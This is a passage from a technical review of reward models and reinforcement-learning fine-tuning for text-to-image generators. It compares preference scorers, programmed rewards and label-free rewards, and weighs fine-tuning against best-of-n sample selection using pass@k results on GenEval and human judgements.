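*IterComp* is the most direct attempt to retrain the reward and the generator in turn. Zhang and colleagues used six image generators to make pictures for 3,500 prompts, and three experts ranked the six pictures for each prompt. The rankings gave 52,500 pairs, which the researchers used to train three reward models: one for attributes such as colour, one for spatial relations, and one for other relations, such as a person holding something. They then fine-tuned SDXL by backpropagation, as in ReFL.

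Each round continued as follows:

1. The updated SDXL drew a new image for each prompt.
2. The current reward model placed it among the six that the experts had ranked, without changing their order.
3. The researchers retrained the reward models on the longer rankings.
4. They fine-tuned SDXL again with the new reward models.

After three rounds, the average score on T2I-CompBench rose from SDXL's 0.4441 to 0.5554, compared with 0.4639 for a version of SDXL trained with ImageReward. The spatial score rose from 0.2032 to 0.3196, so backpropagation can improve layout, at least with a reward model trained for that purpose.

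It is hard to say how much of this came from repeating the loop, because Zhang and colleagues also added pictures from new generators, such as Stable Cascade, between rounds. Later rounds therefore had better examples as well as more training. They plot their results by round and report that both accuracy and aesthetic quality improved significantly. They stopped at three rounds because the model's preferences were gradually settling. The prompts that the experts ranked also came from T2I-CompBench, which gives the method an advantage on that benchmark.

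More importantly, no person judged the new images. The reward model ranked them and then learned from its own rankings. If it overrated five-legged chairs in the first round, it would rank them near the top, and training on those rankings in the second round would reinforce the error. The experts' original rankings limit this somewhat, but they can't correct a fault that none of the six generators had. IterComp is decent evidence that a developer can retrain both networks in turn without the process failing, but weak evidence about what new human judgements would add.

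Human evaluations of each round are rare. Zhang and colleagues ran a user study with 41 people and 20,500 votes, in which IterComp did well against five other methods, but the study covered only the final model. A better test would give two teams the same number of human judgements, with one team collecting them all at the start and the other collecting them over several rounds. New raters would compare the two generators after each round.

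HERO comes closer to the full loop because a person judges new images in every round. However, it used feedback from one person on one prompt at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether rounds of feedback from thousands of people on thousands of prompts would help as much.

Another approach updates the scorer without collecting new human judgements. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the scorer against the generator. The scorer learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones, and the generator is rewarded for images that the scorer classifies as reference pictures. If the generator exploits a weakness in the scorer, the scorer can learn to recognise the resulting images. The method won 70% of comparisons on image quality in the PickScore experiments and 85.3% on aesthetics in the text experiments, presumably against Flow-GRPO trained on the same scores. Some of the bias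 in the original scores remained. The method in a sense returns to the strategy of supervised fine-tuning, because its standard is a set of good pictures instead of people's judgements. *CoRe* also retrains its reward model alongside the generator, but for video.

More rounds can also make the images less varied. *FABRIC* (2023) tested repeated feedback without training, by using the images a person liked and disliked as references for the next batch. Automatic scores improved with more rounds, by much more than when the program simply drew extra images. On Wu and colleagues' preference score, the method beat a LoRA trained to raise that score. But after a handful of rounds, it often produced nearly the same image every time. Each round concentrated on what had already won approval, which left the person fewer different images to choose from. Overtraining can't explain this, because FABRIC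 doesn't change the model's weights.

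## Which instructions a reward model can capture

The generator learns only what changes the score, however long it is trained. If two images get the same score, training does not favour either, even if only one shows what the user asked for. A short program can score how well an image follows some instructions, others need a network trained on people's choices, and a few may have no good scorer.

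Much of the recent evidence comes from programmed rewards, for which nobody rated any images. An object detector or a text reader supplied the reward when Flow-GRPO improved counting, position and lettering, and when Zhang and Liu's model learned to put a cup to the left of an umbrella. These results are strong evidence that a generator can learn a rule that a programmer can write down, but only weak evidence that it can learn something people recognise even though they can't define it.

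### Counts, colours, positions and lettering

For "five red chairs to the left of a table", the detector finds the objects with their boxes and colours, and a program compares them with the request. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, set out the usual formulas. The one for counting is the one from the chair example in the previous section. The one for lettering is

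reward = max(0, 1 − edits / length)

Here "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text, and "length" is the number of characters requested, excluding spaces. If a bakery sign should say FRESH BREAD and the image says FRESH BRED, one edit is needed for ten characters, so the reward is 0.9. A text score of 0.98 therefore means roughly 2% of the characters are wrong on average. The share of images with every letter right could be much lower than 98%.

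Scores on these tasks are now close to the maximum. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.97 on GenEval after Wang and colleagues trained it together with a prompt rewriter in PromptRL. It scored 0.99 on both counting and position, and its lowest score was 0.90, for giving two objects their own colours. A separate run with the text reader as the reward scored 0.98 on prompts like those in training, and 0.91 and 0.95 on two other text benchmarks.

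A programmed reward covers only what its rules check. The detector recognises a fixed list of objects, so it can't check for a samovar if the list doesn't include one. The text reader checks the letters on the bakery sign but not whether they look hand-painted. If the user wants the cup on a man's left, a rule that compares the horizontal positions of two boxes can reward the wrong side.

### What most people prefer

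No rule defines a good-looking picture, so developers train a network on people's choices. The three best-known of these reward models, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore, all date from 2023, but their developers asked people for rather different judgments.

For *ImageReward*, the researchers took 10,000 prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion, with four to nine images for each. Annotators from a professional labelling company scored every image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. They also ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies. Finally, they ranked the images for each prompt. Two months of this produced 136,892 usable pairs, and the network learned from them with the loss

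loss = average over pairs of −log σ(f(better) − f(worse))

where f is the network's score for an image and its prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

The annotators' written guidelines usually ranked fidelity and harmlessness above matching the prompt. Annotators were to put the image that better matched the prompt first only if its match was clearly better and its other faults were slight. So if ImageReward gives a high score to a well-drawn picture with the wrong number of chairs, the network may have learned the guidelines' priorities correctly.

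PickScore's raters had no such guidelines. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a website where people typed their own prompts and saw two images. They chose one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the one they rejected. Each person was judging a picture that they had wanted themselves. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 of these choices so that its scores s₁ and s₂ for two images predict the choice:

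P(first image) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

HPS is the score that Wu and colleagues trained on Discord users' favourite images. They found that it puts less weight than CLIP on a literal match with the prompt and more on beauty. They warn that the choices came from a small group on one Discord channel, many of them experienced prompt writers. Its successors, HPSv2 and HPSv2.1, are now common test scores.

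| Reward model | Whose judgements | What they did | Agreement with people's choices | Agreement of other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | Ranked 4 to 9 images under written guidelines | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| HPS | Discord users | Chose a favourite, usually from four images | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| PickScore | Website visitors | Chose between two images for their own prompt, or a tie | 70.5% | 68.0% |

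The rows use different tests, so they don't show which model is best. Kirstain and colleagues ran all three models on the test they built, where HPS scored 66.7% and ImageReward 61.1%. PickScore had an advantage there because its training data came from the same website. Random guessing scored 56.8%, since the test gave half a point when either the answer or the prediction was a tie.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman based on a comparison with their own friends and colleagues, who saw each prompt without knowing what its author had in mind. These people did only 11 points better than random guessing. Much of what decides a person's choice evidently isn't visible to an outsider in the prompt and the two images, and a reward model has no more information than an outsider does.

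A general preference score can still help a developer choose among outputs. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt, varying the seed and adding some stock phrases. Raters preferred the image with the highest PickScore to an ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But PickScore was sometimes higher for the more attractive image than for the one more faithful to the prompt, so it's a poor substitute for an object detector when the number of objects matters.

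### Actions, relations and long prompts

An object detector can find a woman, a boy and an umbrella, but it is difficult to write a rule that uses their bounding boxes to determine who is handing the umbrella to whom. Developers use vision-language models for this because these models can answer questions about a picture.

DDPO included an early reward for matching the prompt in 2023. Black and colleagues used prompts such as an animal riding a bike or playing chess, and had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each generated image. The reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. This method needed no human labels, but a description can leave out details that the user cares about.

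Later scorers ask about each detail directly, as the OPT2I prompt search does. A language model might split "an old woman hands an umbrella to a boy who is looking away" into five questions:

1. Is there an old woman?
2. Is there a boy?
3. Is there an umbrella?
4. Is the woman handing the umbrella to the boy?
5. Is the boy looking away?

If the reward is the share of questions answered yes, a picture in which the boy hands the umbrella to the woman can still get 0.8, because the easy questions about objects outnumber the one about who hands it to whom. A developer could give the reward only when every answer is yes, but on a long prompt every image in a group might then get zero, and GRPO would get no training signal from that group.

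Errors also accumulate as prompts get longer. If a vision-language model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten answers right for a ten-part prompt only 60% of the time. A better reward would help most with long prompts, since even the best generator that Kamath and colleagues tested usually got some part of them wrong. In OPT2I's failure with the four teacups, the scorer approved images with the wrong number, which suggests that developers should use a detector for counting where they can.

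### Instructions to edit a picture

Editing instructions often include an unstated condition. "Remove the lamp" also means that the rest of the room should stay as it is, so a scorer has to compare the original picture with the edited one. EditReward, a reward model trained to agree with human judgements of edits, makes this comparison and gives a single score.

Wang and colleagues applied PromptRL to FLUX.1-Kontext, a generator that takes a picture and an instruction. They used 10,000 picture-instruction pairs and about 60,000 generated images. The rewriter could see the original picture, so it could turn a vague instruction into one about the objects in that picture. The table gives EditReward scores by type of edit.

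| Version | Swap object | Style | Add object | Change attribute | Environment | Remove object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| With an untrained rewriter | 1.35 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| After joint training, rewriter off | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.56 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| After joint training, rewriter on | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.72 | 1.24 | 1.43 |

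The untrained rewriter worsened results most for attribute changes, such as recolouring a car. It may have added details to instructions that were already complete. The rewriter helped after joint training, but about 70% of the total gain remained with it switched off, so most of the improvement came from changes to the generator's weights.

Removal improved most, from 0.55 to 1.24. This is encouraging for instructions about what should be absent, because the scorer has access to the original image. But EditReward apparently provided both the training signal and the final score, so a human comparison of the edits would make these numbers more convincing.

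### One number for several wishes

Suppose a reward is the average of two scores, one for matching the prompt and one for looks. One image gets 0.9 for match and 0.3 for looks, and another gets 0.3 for match and 0.9 for looks. Both get a reward of 0.6, so the reward doesn't distinguish an image with the right content that needs better lighting from a beautiful image with the wrong content.

A model trained on overall choices has the same problem, and the developer can't even look up the two parts. In *ImageReward*, for example, annotators scored match and fidelity separately and ticked boxes for specific faults, but the loss used only their rankings. The model's single score therefore combines all these judgments in proportions that nobody chose explicitly.

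Liang and colleagues' network keeps this detail because it predicts separate scores and the faults people mark in an image. A developer can use these scores to set conditions, such as rewarding beauty only in images that match the prompt well enough. However, people need more time to annotate each image this way than to choose between two pictures.

Developers can also train on several rewards at once, but they must decide how to weight them. PickScore values are around 22, while GenEval scores lie between 0 and 1, so a plain sum would depend on the units. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe Multi-GRPO, which computes the advantage separately for each reward and then takes a weighted sum. Developers still have to choose the weights, but the rewards' different scales no longer affect the sum.

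Wang and colleagues assigned one reward to each training prompt, so they didn't need weights to combine the rewards. The detector scored images for the GenEval prompts, the text reader scored those for the text prompts, and PickScore scored the rest. They then normalised the scores separately for each reward and compared the resulting model with three others, each trained on only one of the rewards.

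| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models, one reward each | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One model, all three rewards | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

One model can evidently learn all three tasks quite well. By PickScore's formula, a gap of 0.11 means people would prefer the specialist's image about 53% of the time, a difference few users would notice. The loss in accuracy on GenEval is larger, because the error rate more than doubled from 3% to 7%.

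Tagging has a drawback for a user who wants several things in the same picture. No training prompt was scored for both beauty and spelling, so the model was never rewarded for making a poster that was both beautiful and correctly worded, though it may combine the two skills anyway.

Researchers disagree about how much training on a single preference reward harms skills the reward doesn't measure. The GenEval score of 0.54 for Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, which Kim and Cho also list, is well below the original model's. But *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the public version of that model and got 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the original. Different sampling settings or different versions of the weights may explain the gap. The claim that training on preference alone damages composition therefore deserves some caution.

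### Rewards that need no human labels

A reward can also come from the generator itself. Kim and Cho's method, SOLACE, adds fresh noise to a finished image and measures how accurately the generator can identify that noise. A small error counts as high self-confidence and earns a high reward. The idea is that a generator trained on a huge number of captioned pictures should identify the noise more accurately when the image is realistic and matches its prompt.

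Kim and Cho trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and reported that GenEval rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. In a study, 40 participants also tended to prefer the trained model's images for their appeal and for how well they matched the prompt. But training on too many of the denoising steps produced blank or textureless images, since noise is very easy to identify on a blank background.

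Lee, Kim and Choi argue that this weakness affects the reward from the start. They generated 16 images for each test prompt and compared self-confidence with the size of the compressed image file, a rough measure of detail. The correlation was about −0.75, so simpler images tended to get higher rewards. When two images for the same prompt differed in correctness, self-confidence ranked the more correct one higher only 48% of the time on GenEval and 51% on text, about the same as chance.

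Lee, Kim and Choi also found almost no benefit when they tested SOLACE's public weights. The GenEval score rose from 0.687 to 0.692, and text accuracy stayed at 0.626. Their own training run with the self-confidence reward did far worse, scoring 0.474 on GenEval. These results considerably weaken the case for using plain self-confidence as a reward, though they were testing a competitor to their own method.

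Their reward, CANDOR, measures how much the prompt helps:

D = log(error without the prompt / error with the prompt)

Suppose the errors for a detailed picture are 0.40 without the prompt and 0.36 with it, and those for a plain picture are 0.20 and 0.19. Self-confidence scores the plain picture higher because its error with the prompt is smaller. CANDOR scores the detailed picture higher, with D = 0.105 against 0.051, because the prompt reduces its error by a larger proportion. If extra detail doubles a picture's errors both with and without the prompt, D stays the same.

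CANDOR ranked the more correct image higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text. This signal is noisy, but training averages it over many images. With CANDOR as the only reward, text accuracy rose from 0.626 to 0.704, the GenEval score only from 0.687 to 0.706, and the ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.09. Stronger guidance, which also exaggerates the prompt's effect, did not raise the original model's text accuracy above 0.644. Lee and colleagues tested the method on only one generator.

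Such a reward can reflect only what the generator already associates with the words in the prompt. If training captions used "left" inconsistently, knowing the prompt will hardly reduce the error on a picture with the cup on the left, so CANDOR will hardly reward that picture. The reward also can't capture preferences that captions never mention. It may help a generator apply knowledge it often fails to use, but it can't determine what a user meant by an ambiguous request.

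### Negation, irony, ugliness and private taste

Some reward models can capture negation. A detector can check that an image of "a street with no cars" contains no cars, and a vision-language model can answer a question whose correct answer is no. Reward models built on CLIP are a more doubtful choice, because CLIP's encoders handled reworded positions badly and may also miss the effect of a small word like "no". A different scorer makes more sense for such prompts.

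Raters can judge an ironic image reliably only if they recognize the irony. For example, a motivational poster for giving up should probably look as earnest as a real one, but a rater who takes the request literally may prefer a gloomy picture. *ImageReward*'s annotators received machine translations of the prompts into Chinese and were advised to search for unfamiliar references or, if necessary, to judge the image without understanding every word. This is reasonable for landscapes and portraits, but translations often lose irony. The annotators' scores were also lowest for abstract prompts, although the researchers attributed this to the generator and to poorly written prompts.

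Requests for deliberately ugly images conflict with most preference data, which favors attractive ones. Someone who asks for a blurred, badly lit party photo from a cheap phone wants faults that ImageReward's annotators could mark as problems, and raters can let their general taste override the request. The obstacle is the question raters were asked. A developer could instead ask which image looks most like a bad phone photo, which people could judge well.

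Private taste is harder, because no question to a crowd will reveal it. HERO showed that a model can learn one person's liking for snow or greenery, but only by training separately for that person. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, found a cheaper way. A shared network gives each image 50 scores, which the researchers derived from about 500 visual attributes such as mood, palette and composition. A user's reward is then a weighted sum:

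reward for user u = λ₁ · score₁ + λ₂ · score₂ + … + λ₅₀ · score₅₀

Only the weights λ differ between users. The program fits them to each user's past choices and, when there are few of them, pulls the weights towards the average user's.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 people from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, predicting 50 held-out choices for each. For people with 31 to 60 earlier choices, personal weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices correctly, while shared weights predicted 69.3%. This gap is a fair measure of how much a common reward misses about individual tastes, at least those that the 50 scores can express. The scores can't express a wish for a kitchen that looks like one's grandmother's.

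For each user, the researchers kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted the seed to raise that user's reward. They report that the resulting images won 63.0% of comparisons with the ordinary generator's. This approach makes more sense for personal taste than changing the weights that every other user depends on.

### What would show that an instruction is out of reach

Reward training may be able to capture a kind of instruction even if an existing reward model does poorly on it. The model may have seen very few examples, or its raters may have answered the wrong question. A better test for ironic prompts, for example, would ask the people who wrote them what they meant, then have other people read the explanations and judge which images succeed. If these judges still agreed with the writers only about as often as chance predicts, there would be no shared standard for a common reward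 to learn, though a personal reward might still work.

If people did agree, the developer could train scorers on more and more of their judgements and test them on new prompts. For general preference, *ImageReward*'s accuracy rose from 63.1% with 1,000 training prompts to 65.1% with about 8,000, which is almost the rate at which its annotators agreed. If accuracy on irony levelled off far below human agreement for several kinds of network, that would be good evidence that current scorers can't capture the instruction.

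The developer would also need to train a generator on the best scorer and have new people judge the results. If the scorer ranked images as people do and the generator still didn't improve, the problem would be in the generator or the training method, so a better scorer wouldn't fix it.

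## Whether fine-tuning adds ability or selects what sampling would find

Instead of fine-tuning, a developer with a good scorer could generate several images with the original model and keep the one that scores highest. Whether this works as well as fine-tuning depends on how often the original model produces a suitable image. If it fails hundreds of times in a row, selection is not a realistic substitute.

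### An early test with human raters

Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning with selecting the best of several samples in 2023. For each of their 120 test prompts, they drew 16 images from the original Stable Diffusion and kept the four that their reward model scored highest. Nine raters compared these with four random images. On 46% of the prompts, at least seven raters judged that the selected images matched the text better, and image quality did not decline. Fine-tuning had reached 50% in the same kind of test.

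They then compared the two methods directly. By the same seven-vote standard, the fine-tuned model matched the text better on 20% of the prompts, and selection did on 10%. The fine-tuned model had better image quality on only 3% of the prompts, and selection did on 20%.

The small gap on prompt matching is expected, because this form of fine-tuning mostly trained the generator to copy its own good images. The result is weaker evidence about later methods that keep generating new images during training.

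### Counting how many tries a prompt needs

Measuring what selection could achieve requires an estimate of how often at least one of several images is correct. This quantity is called pass@k, where k is the number of images. If a researcher draws n images for a prompt and m of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k images picked at random from the n include no correct one.

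Suppose 4 of 32 images are correct, so a single image has a 0.125 probability of being correct. The probability that eight images drawn from the 32 include none of the four is 24/32 × 23/31 × 22/30 × 21/29, or about 0.30, so pass@8, the probability that at least one of the eight is correct, is about 0.70. Pass@k is the most that selection could achieve, because it assumes that whoever chooses among the images always recognises a correct one.

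Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 32 more with the public version trained with Flow-GRPO. Both models used the same seeds, and none of the prompts had appeared in training. The table's last column gives the smallest k at which the original model's pass@k reaches the trained model's single-image success rate.

| Skill | pass@1, original | pass@1, trained | pass@32, original | pass@32, trained | Original images needed to match one trained image |
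|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Two objects with their own colours | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 128 |

On the first four skills, the trained model more often solves prompts that the original model already solved sometimes. Zhang and Liu call this "sharpening". They call a gain "unlocking" if it comes on prompts that the original model did not solve in a set number of samples, here 32.

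The first four rows can't show that training only sharpens those skills, because the original model had already solved 347 of their 353 prompts at least once. That left only six prompts for training to unlock. It unlocked "a carrot and a couch", which went from 0 correct images out of 32 to 31. It didn't help with "a purple bear", because both models drew a purple toy, which GenEval's detector classifies as a teddy bear and rejects.

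The results differ for position prompts. For 31 of the 100 position prompts, the original model produced no correct image across 32 seeds, while 93% of the trained model's images for those prompts were correct. When Zhang and Liu generated 128 images per prompt from the original model, 11 prompts still had no correct image, giving a pass@128 of 0.89. The trained model reached 0.94 with one image per prompt, and 92% of its images for those 11 prompts were correct.

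The prompt for a cup to the left of an umbrella is one of the 31 unlocked prompts, although the original model got it right in 4 of 128 images. At that success rate, a set of 32 images would have no correct ones about 36% of the time. So a prompt can count as "unlocked" even if the original model sometimes draws it correctly. Zero successes in 32 images suggest a success rate below about 9%, and zero in 128 suggest a rate below about 2.3%.

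After training on position, the model's success rate on a prompt did not depend on how often the original model got that prompt right, which is a better reason to think that something more than sharpening happened. The table groups prompts by how many of the original model's 32 images were correct and gives the trained model's average success rate for each group.

| Correct images out of 32 before training | 0 | 1–2 | 3–8 | 9–16 |
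|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position prompts | 93% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| All other prompts | 31% | 44% | 82% | 93% |

If training only made existing successes more frequent, prompts with more successes before training should do better after it. Every skill except position follows this pattern.

For "a dog right of a tie", the original model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Both objects appeared in 30 of the 32 images, but never in the requested arrangement. Across the 31 unsolved prompts, the original model drew 128 images per prompt and arranged the objects correctly in only 5% of the images that contained both. The trained model did so 98% of the time. The original model could draw the objects but was strongly biased toward another layout.

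### How much of the gain selection recovers

Zhang and Liu calculated how much of the trained model's gain a developer would recover by using the training reward to choose among the original model's images. For each prompt, they capped the original model's pass@k at the trained model's success rate, so that a surplus on one prompt couldn't offset a shortfall on another.

| Images drawn per prompt | 4 | 8 | 32 |
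|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain recovered, position | 26% | 41% | 63% |
| Share of the gain recovered, other five skills | 76% | 90% | 97% |

Position accounts for 35% of the total gain. For the other 65%, a developer could have achieved almost the same result without training by generating eight images per request and using this detector to pick the best. Across the whole benchmark, the original model needs 31 images to match one from the trained model, but this overall figure hides the difference between position and the other skills, since no single skill needs a number close to 31.

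Text rendering shows both kinds of gain. Zhang and Liu tested a different Flow-GRPO model, trained with a text reader as the reward, on 200 prompts that each asked for a quoted string. The share of images with the exact string rose from 19% to 64%, a rate the original model could match if given 12 tries per prompt. But pass@32, the share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32, also rose, from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the 42 strings that the original model never wrote correctly in 32 images, the trained model wrote 37 correctly at least once. "Unlock Secrets" went from 0 correct images in 32 to 28. Neither model wrote "Mitochondria Powerhouse" correctly.

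Long strings gained the most in pass@32 because the original model failed on more of them. However, most of the 42 strings remained difficult after training, with an average success rate of 35%.

### What people find when they judge the images

All of these figures depend on the scorers that supplied the training rewards. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the same trained model with three human judges who did not know which model had made each image. He wrote 398 new prompts in GenEval's style for the test, 79 of which specified a position.

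In one test, a person looked through up to eight images from the original model until they found a correct one. On prompts that did not specify a position, the first three images included a correct one 76.2% of the time, about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct (75.9%). On position prompts, the person found a correct image among eight 51.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single image from the trained model. Judging the original model's images in sequence may have made people slightly lenient towards them, but this could hardly explain a gap of 40 points.

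These results agree with Zhang and Liu's on which skill differs, but selection looks a little better on the others, which may be partly due to the judge. Bhatnagar found that detectors like the one used for the reward wrongly rejected more of the original model's correct images than of the trained model's, especially when the prompt mentioned colours. Any comparison that relies on such a detector will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of training.

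People can't look through the images for every request, so he also tested automatic selection. A vision-language model with eight billion parameters answered whether each of 16 images showed the prompt, and the program kept the image with the most confident yes. People judged the chosen image correct for 70.4% of the prompts, compared with 75.9% for one image from the trained model. In a second round with new images, the gap was 6.5 points. On prompts that didn't specify a position, the selected images scored about two points higher than the trained model's, which is within the margin of error. On position prompts, they scored 37 and 39 points lower in the two rounds.

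Automatic selection often fails because the scorer picks a wrong image when a correct one is available. Bhatnagar's automatic judges marked at least one of 16 images correct for 75.6% of the prompts, but the vision-language model picked a correct one for only 58.8%. A better scorer would improve selection a lot, but much less for prompts about position, where often none of the images is correct.

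Bhatnagar also looked for prompts that only one of the models could solve. With up to 128 images from each model, the trained model alone solved 20 of the 398 prompts and the original alone solved 3, or 5 after the judges agreed on stricter written rules. When he drew 1,024 images from the original model for each of those 20 prompts, it solved 10, though few users would generate several hundred images to get one success. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

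### How one training run could do both

Flow-GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so if none of the 24 images shows the cup on the left, no comparison favours that arrangement. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of such a group is

(1 − p)²⁴

At p = 0.16, the average for position, the chance that a group contains no correct image is about 1.5%. At p = 0.02, it is about 62%, so the model could not learn the arrangement from most groups.

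The model can still learn from those groups to draw both objects, even if it has never placed them correctly, because the training reward gives partial credit. An image with both objects in the wrong arrangement scores 0.75, and one with an object missing or doubled scores about 0.33. But the model can't respond to repeated failure by trying more varied layouts, because the developer fixes how much random noise each step adds.

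All prompts share the same weights, so training on one prompt can improve the images for another. If each prompt had its own model, training would mostly produce sharpening. Suppose the original model fails on many position prompts for the same reason, perhaps because the word "left" has little effect on its images. When it happens to draw a dog to the left of a chair and gets a high reward, the update strengthens the word's effect. That also helps with the prompt for a cup on the left, even if no image with the cup on the left has ever earned a reward.

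Zhang and Liu conclude that unlocking requires three conditions: many prompts share a fault, the model sometimes succeeds on those prompts, and the training mix includes enough of them. Position prompts met all three and made up 41% of the training prompts. The purple bear prompt didn't meet the first, because the mistake comes from how the model interprets one phrase.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Success on single-object prompts rose from 84% to 98% even though none appeared in training, so updates made for some prompts do help with others. In a separate experiment on 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar had either the original or the trained model start each image and the other finish it. When the trained model did only the first 8 of the 40 steps, 89% of the gain remained, compared with 30% when it did only the last 32. Early steps settle the layout,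 so we would expect this result if training had mainly corrected the layout.

The central claim is that updates from different position prompts push the weights in the same direction, but Zhang and Liu did not measure this. In their own smaller training runs, sharpening came first and unlocking only later, which fits the idea that a shared correction has to build up over many prompts.

Learning from groups without a success may also do harm. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examined seven problems that a language model solved occasionally before training. Four versions trained with GRPO failed on all seven in all 256 attempts. On one problem, the original model gave the right answer once in 256 attempts, and the trained versions gave the original model's most common wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Using supervised fine-tuning on correct answers instead of GRPO raised the number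 of successes to 39. Zhang and Liu saw very little of this harm in images, where only one of the 553 prompts lost more than 10 points after training.

### The full wine glass

It is hard for a generator to learn from a pass-or-fail check when every image fails, but people can still rank the failures. A popular example is the "completely full wine glass". Most photographs show wine glasses partly full, and many generators draw them that way even when prompted for a full one.

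*Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* (Pyatko, 2025) describes how Rapidata, a company that sells human labelling, trained Stable Diffusion on a single prompt for a full wine glass. The model generated 12,800 pairs of images, and two people chose the better image in each pair. The labels cost about $100. If neither glass was full but one was fuller, choosing that one could still move the model towards generating full glasses.

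The raters followed a ranked list of requirements. The first three were exactly one glass, a side view, and a proper stem with the whole bowl visible, and a full glass came fourth. Those three ranked higher because the original model often failed at them too. When Pyatko left out the list and asked only which image matched the prompt better, the model collapsed.

The sample images looked more and more like full glasses, but this is a vendor's demonstration of its own product and gives no success rate before or after training. Pyatko also didn't generate a few hundred images with the original model to check for full glasses, so the example can't show whether training added the ability to draw them or made an existing ability more reliable.

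### The cost of training and of selection

Bhatnagar found that either model took 1.75 seconds to generate an image on an A100 graphics processor, and scoring an image took another 0.04 seconds. Generating and scoring 16 images to choose one therefore took 28.7 seconds, about 16 times as long as generating one image with the trained model.

According to the owner of Flow-GRPO's code, the GenEval training took about 2,000 GPU-hours. If H is the number of hours spent on training, the number of requests after which training becomes cheaper is

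requests = 3,600 · H / (28.7 − 1.75)

which comes to about 267,000 for 2,000 hours. A newer method reports a similar GenEval score after about 90 hours on faster processors, which would lower the figure to about 36,000. A large company serves that many requests very quickly, but a designer working alone never will.

The calculation assumes that the alternative to training is generating 16 images per request. If users choose from three instead, which was enough for the prompts without a position, selection adds only 3.5 seconds of computing per request. Training for 2,000 hours would then save computing only after about two million requests. Many products already show several images at once, so their users are already selecting.

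On position prompts, selecting among samples with a practical scorer did not match the accuracy of fine-tuning at any sampling budget that either study tried.

Training and selection also work together. When the vision-language model chose among 16 of the trained model's images, the success rate rose from 68.0% to 77.8%, according to Bhatnagar's automatic judges. When Zhang and Liu halved the strength of the LoRA, only 59% of images for position prompts were correct, but a set of 16 included at least one correct image 96% of the time. Half strength may therefore be enough for someone who plans to select among images anyway.

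### How general the result is

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and models trained on it with Flow-GRPO. Both studies are preprints, and both used short template prompts like those in the training set, which probably favours the trained model. Bhatnagar ran a smaller check on FLUX.1-dev and found that one image from the trained model matched the best of about six from the original, as picked by a perfect scorer. This was close to the 7.5 images he found for Stable Diffusion. For a model trained with DiffusionNFT, the figure was about five. No person judged the images in either check.

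Other kinds of fine-tuning may add less. *Reflect-DiT* (2025) compared an original generator with versions given supervised fine-tuning or DPO, choosing the best of several images from each. With four images, the GenEval scores were 0.705 for the original, 0.736 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.713 after DPO. With 20 images, they were 0.751, 0.767 and 0.765. The original model with 20 images thus beat either fine-tuned version with four. These gains from fine-tuning are much smaller than Flow-GRPO's, so they were easier to match by choosing from more images.

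A program can also select better by scoring images while they are forming and continuing only with the promising ones. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) reports that its method for steering an unchanged generator scored higher on two benchmarks than choosing the best of four images from a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned models were old, though, and one of them had trained only on prompts about animals doing things. Bhatnagar tried two simpler searches, each using the same amount of compute as drawing 16 images, and gained only 1.8 points with each.

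Both detailed studies used programmed rewards, and pass@k has no clear meaning for a request such as "a poster that feels calm". Lee and colleagues' early comparison is still one of the few that used the same reward model, trained on human judgements, both to select images and to guide fine-tuning.

### What would settle it

A direct test of the shared-weights explanation would train two copies of the same generator, one only on position prompts that the original model sometimes gets right and the other only on position prompts that the original got wrong in all 1,024 images. If the explanation is correct, the first copy should learn to handle both kinds of prompt, while the second should learn to draw the objects but not to position them correctly.

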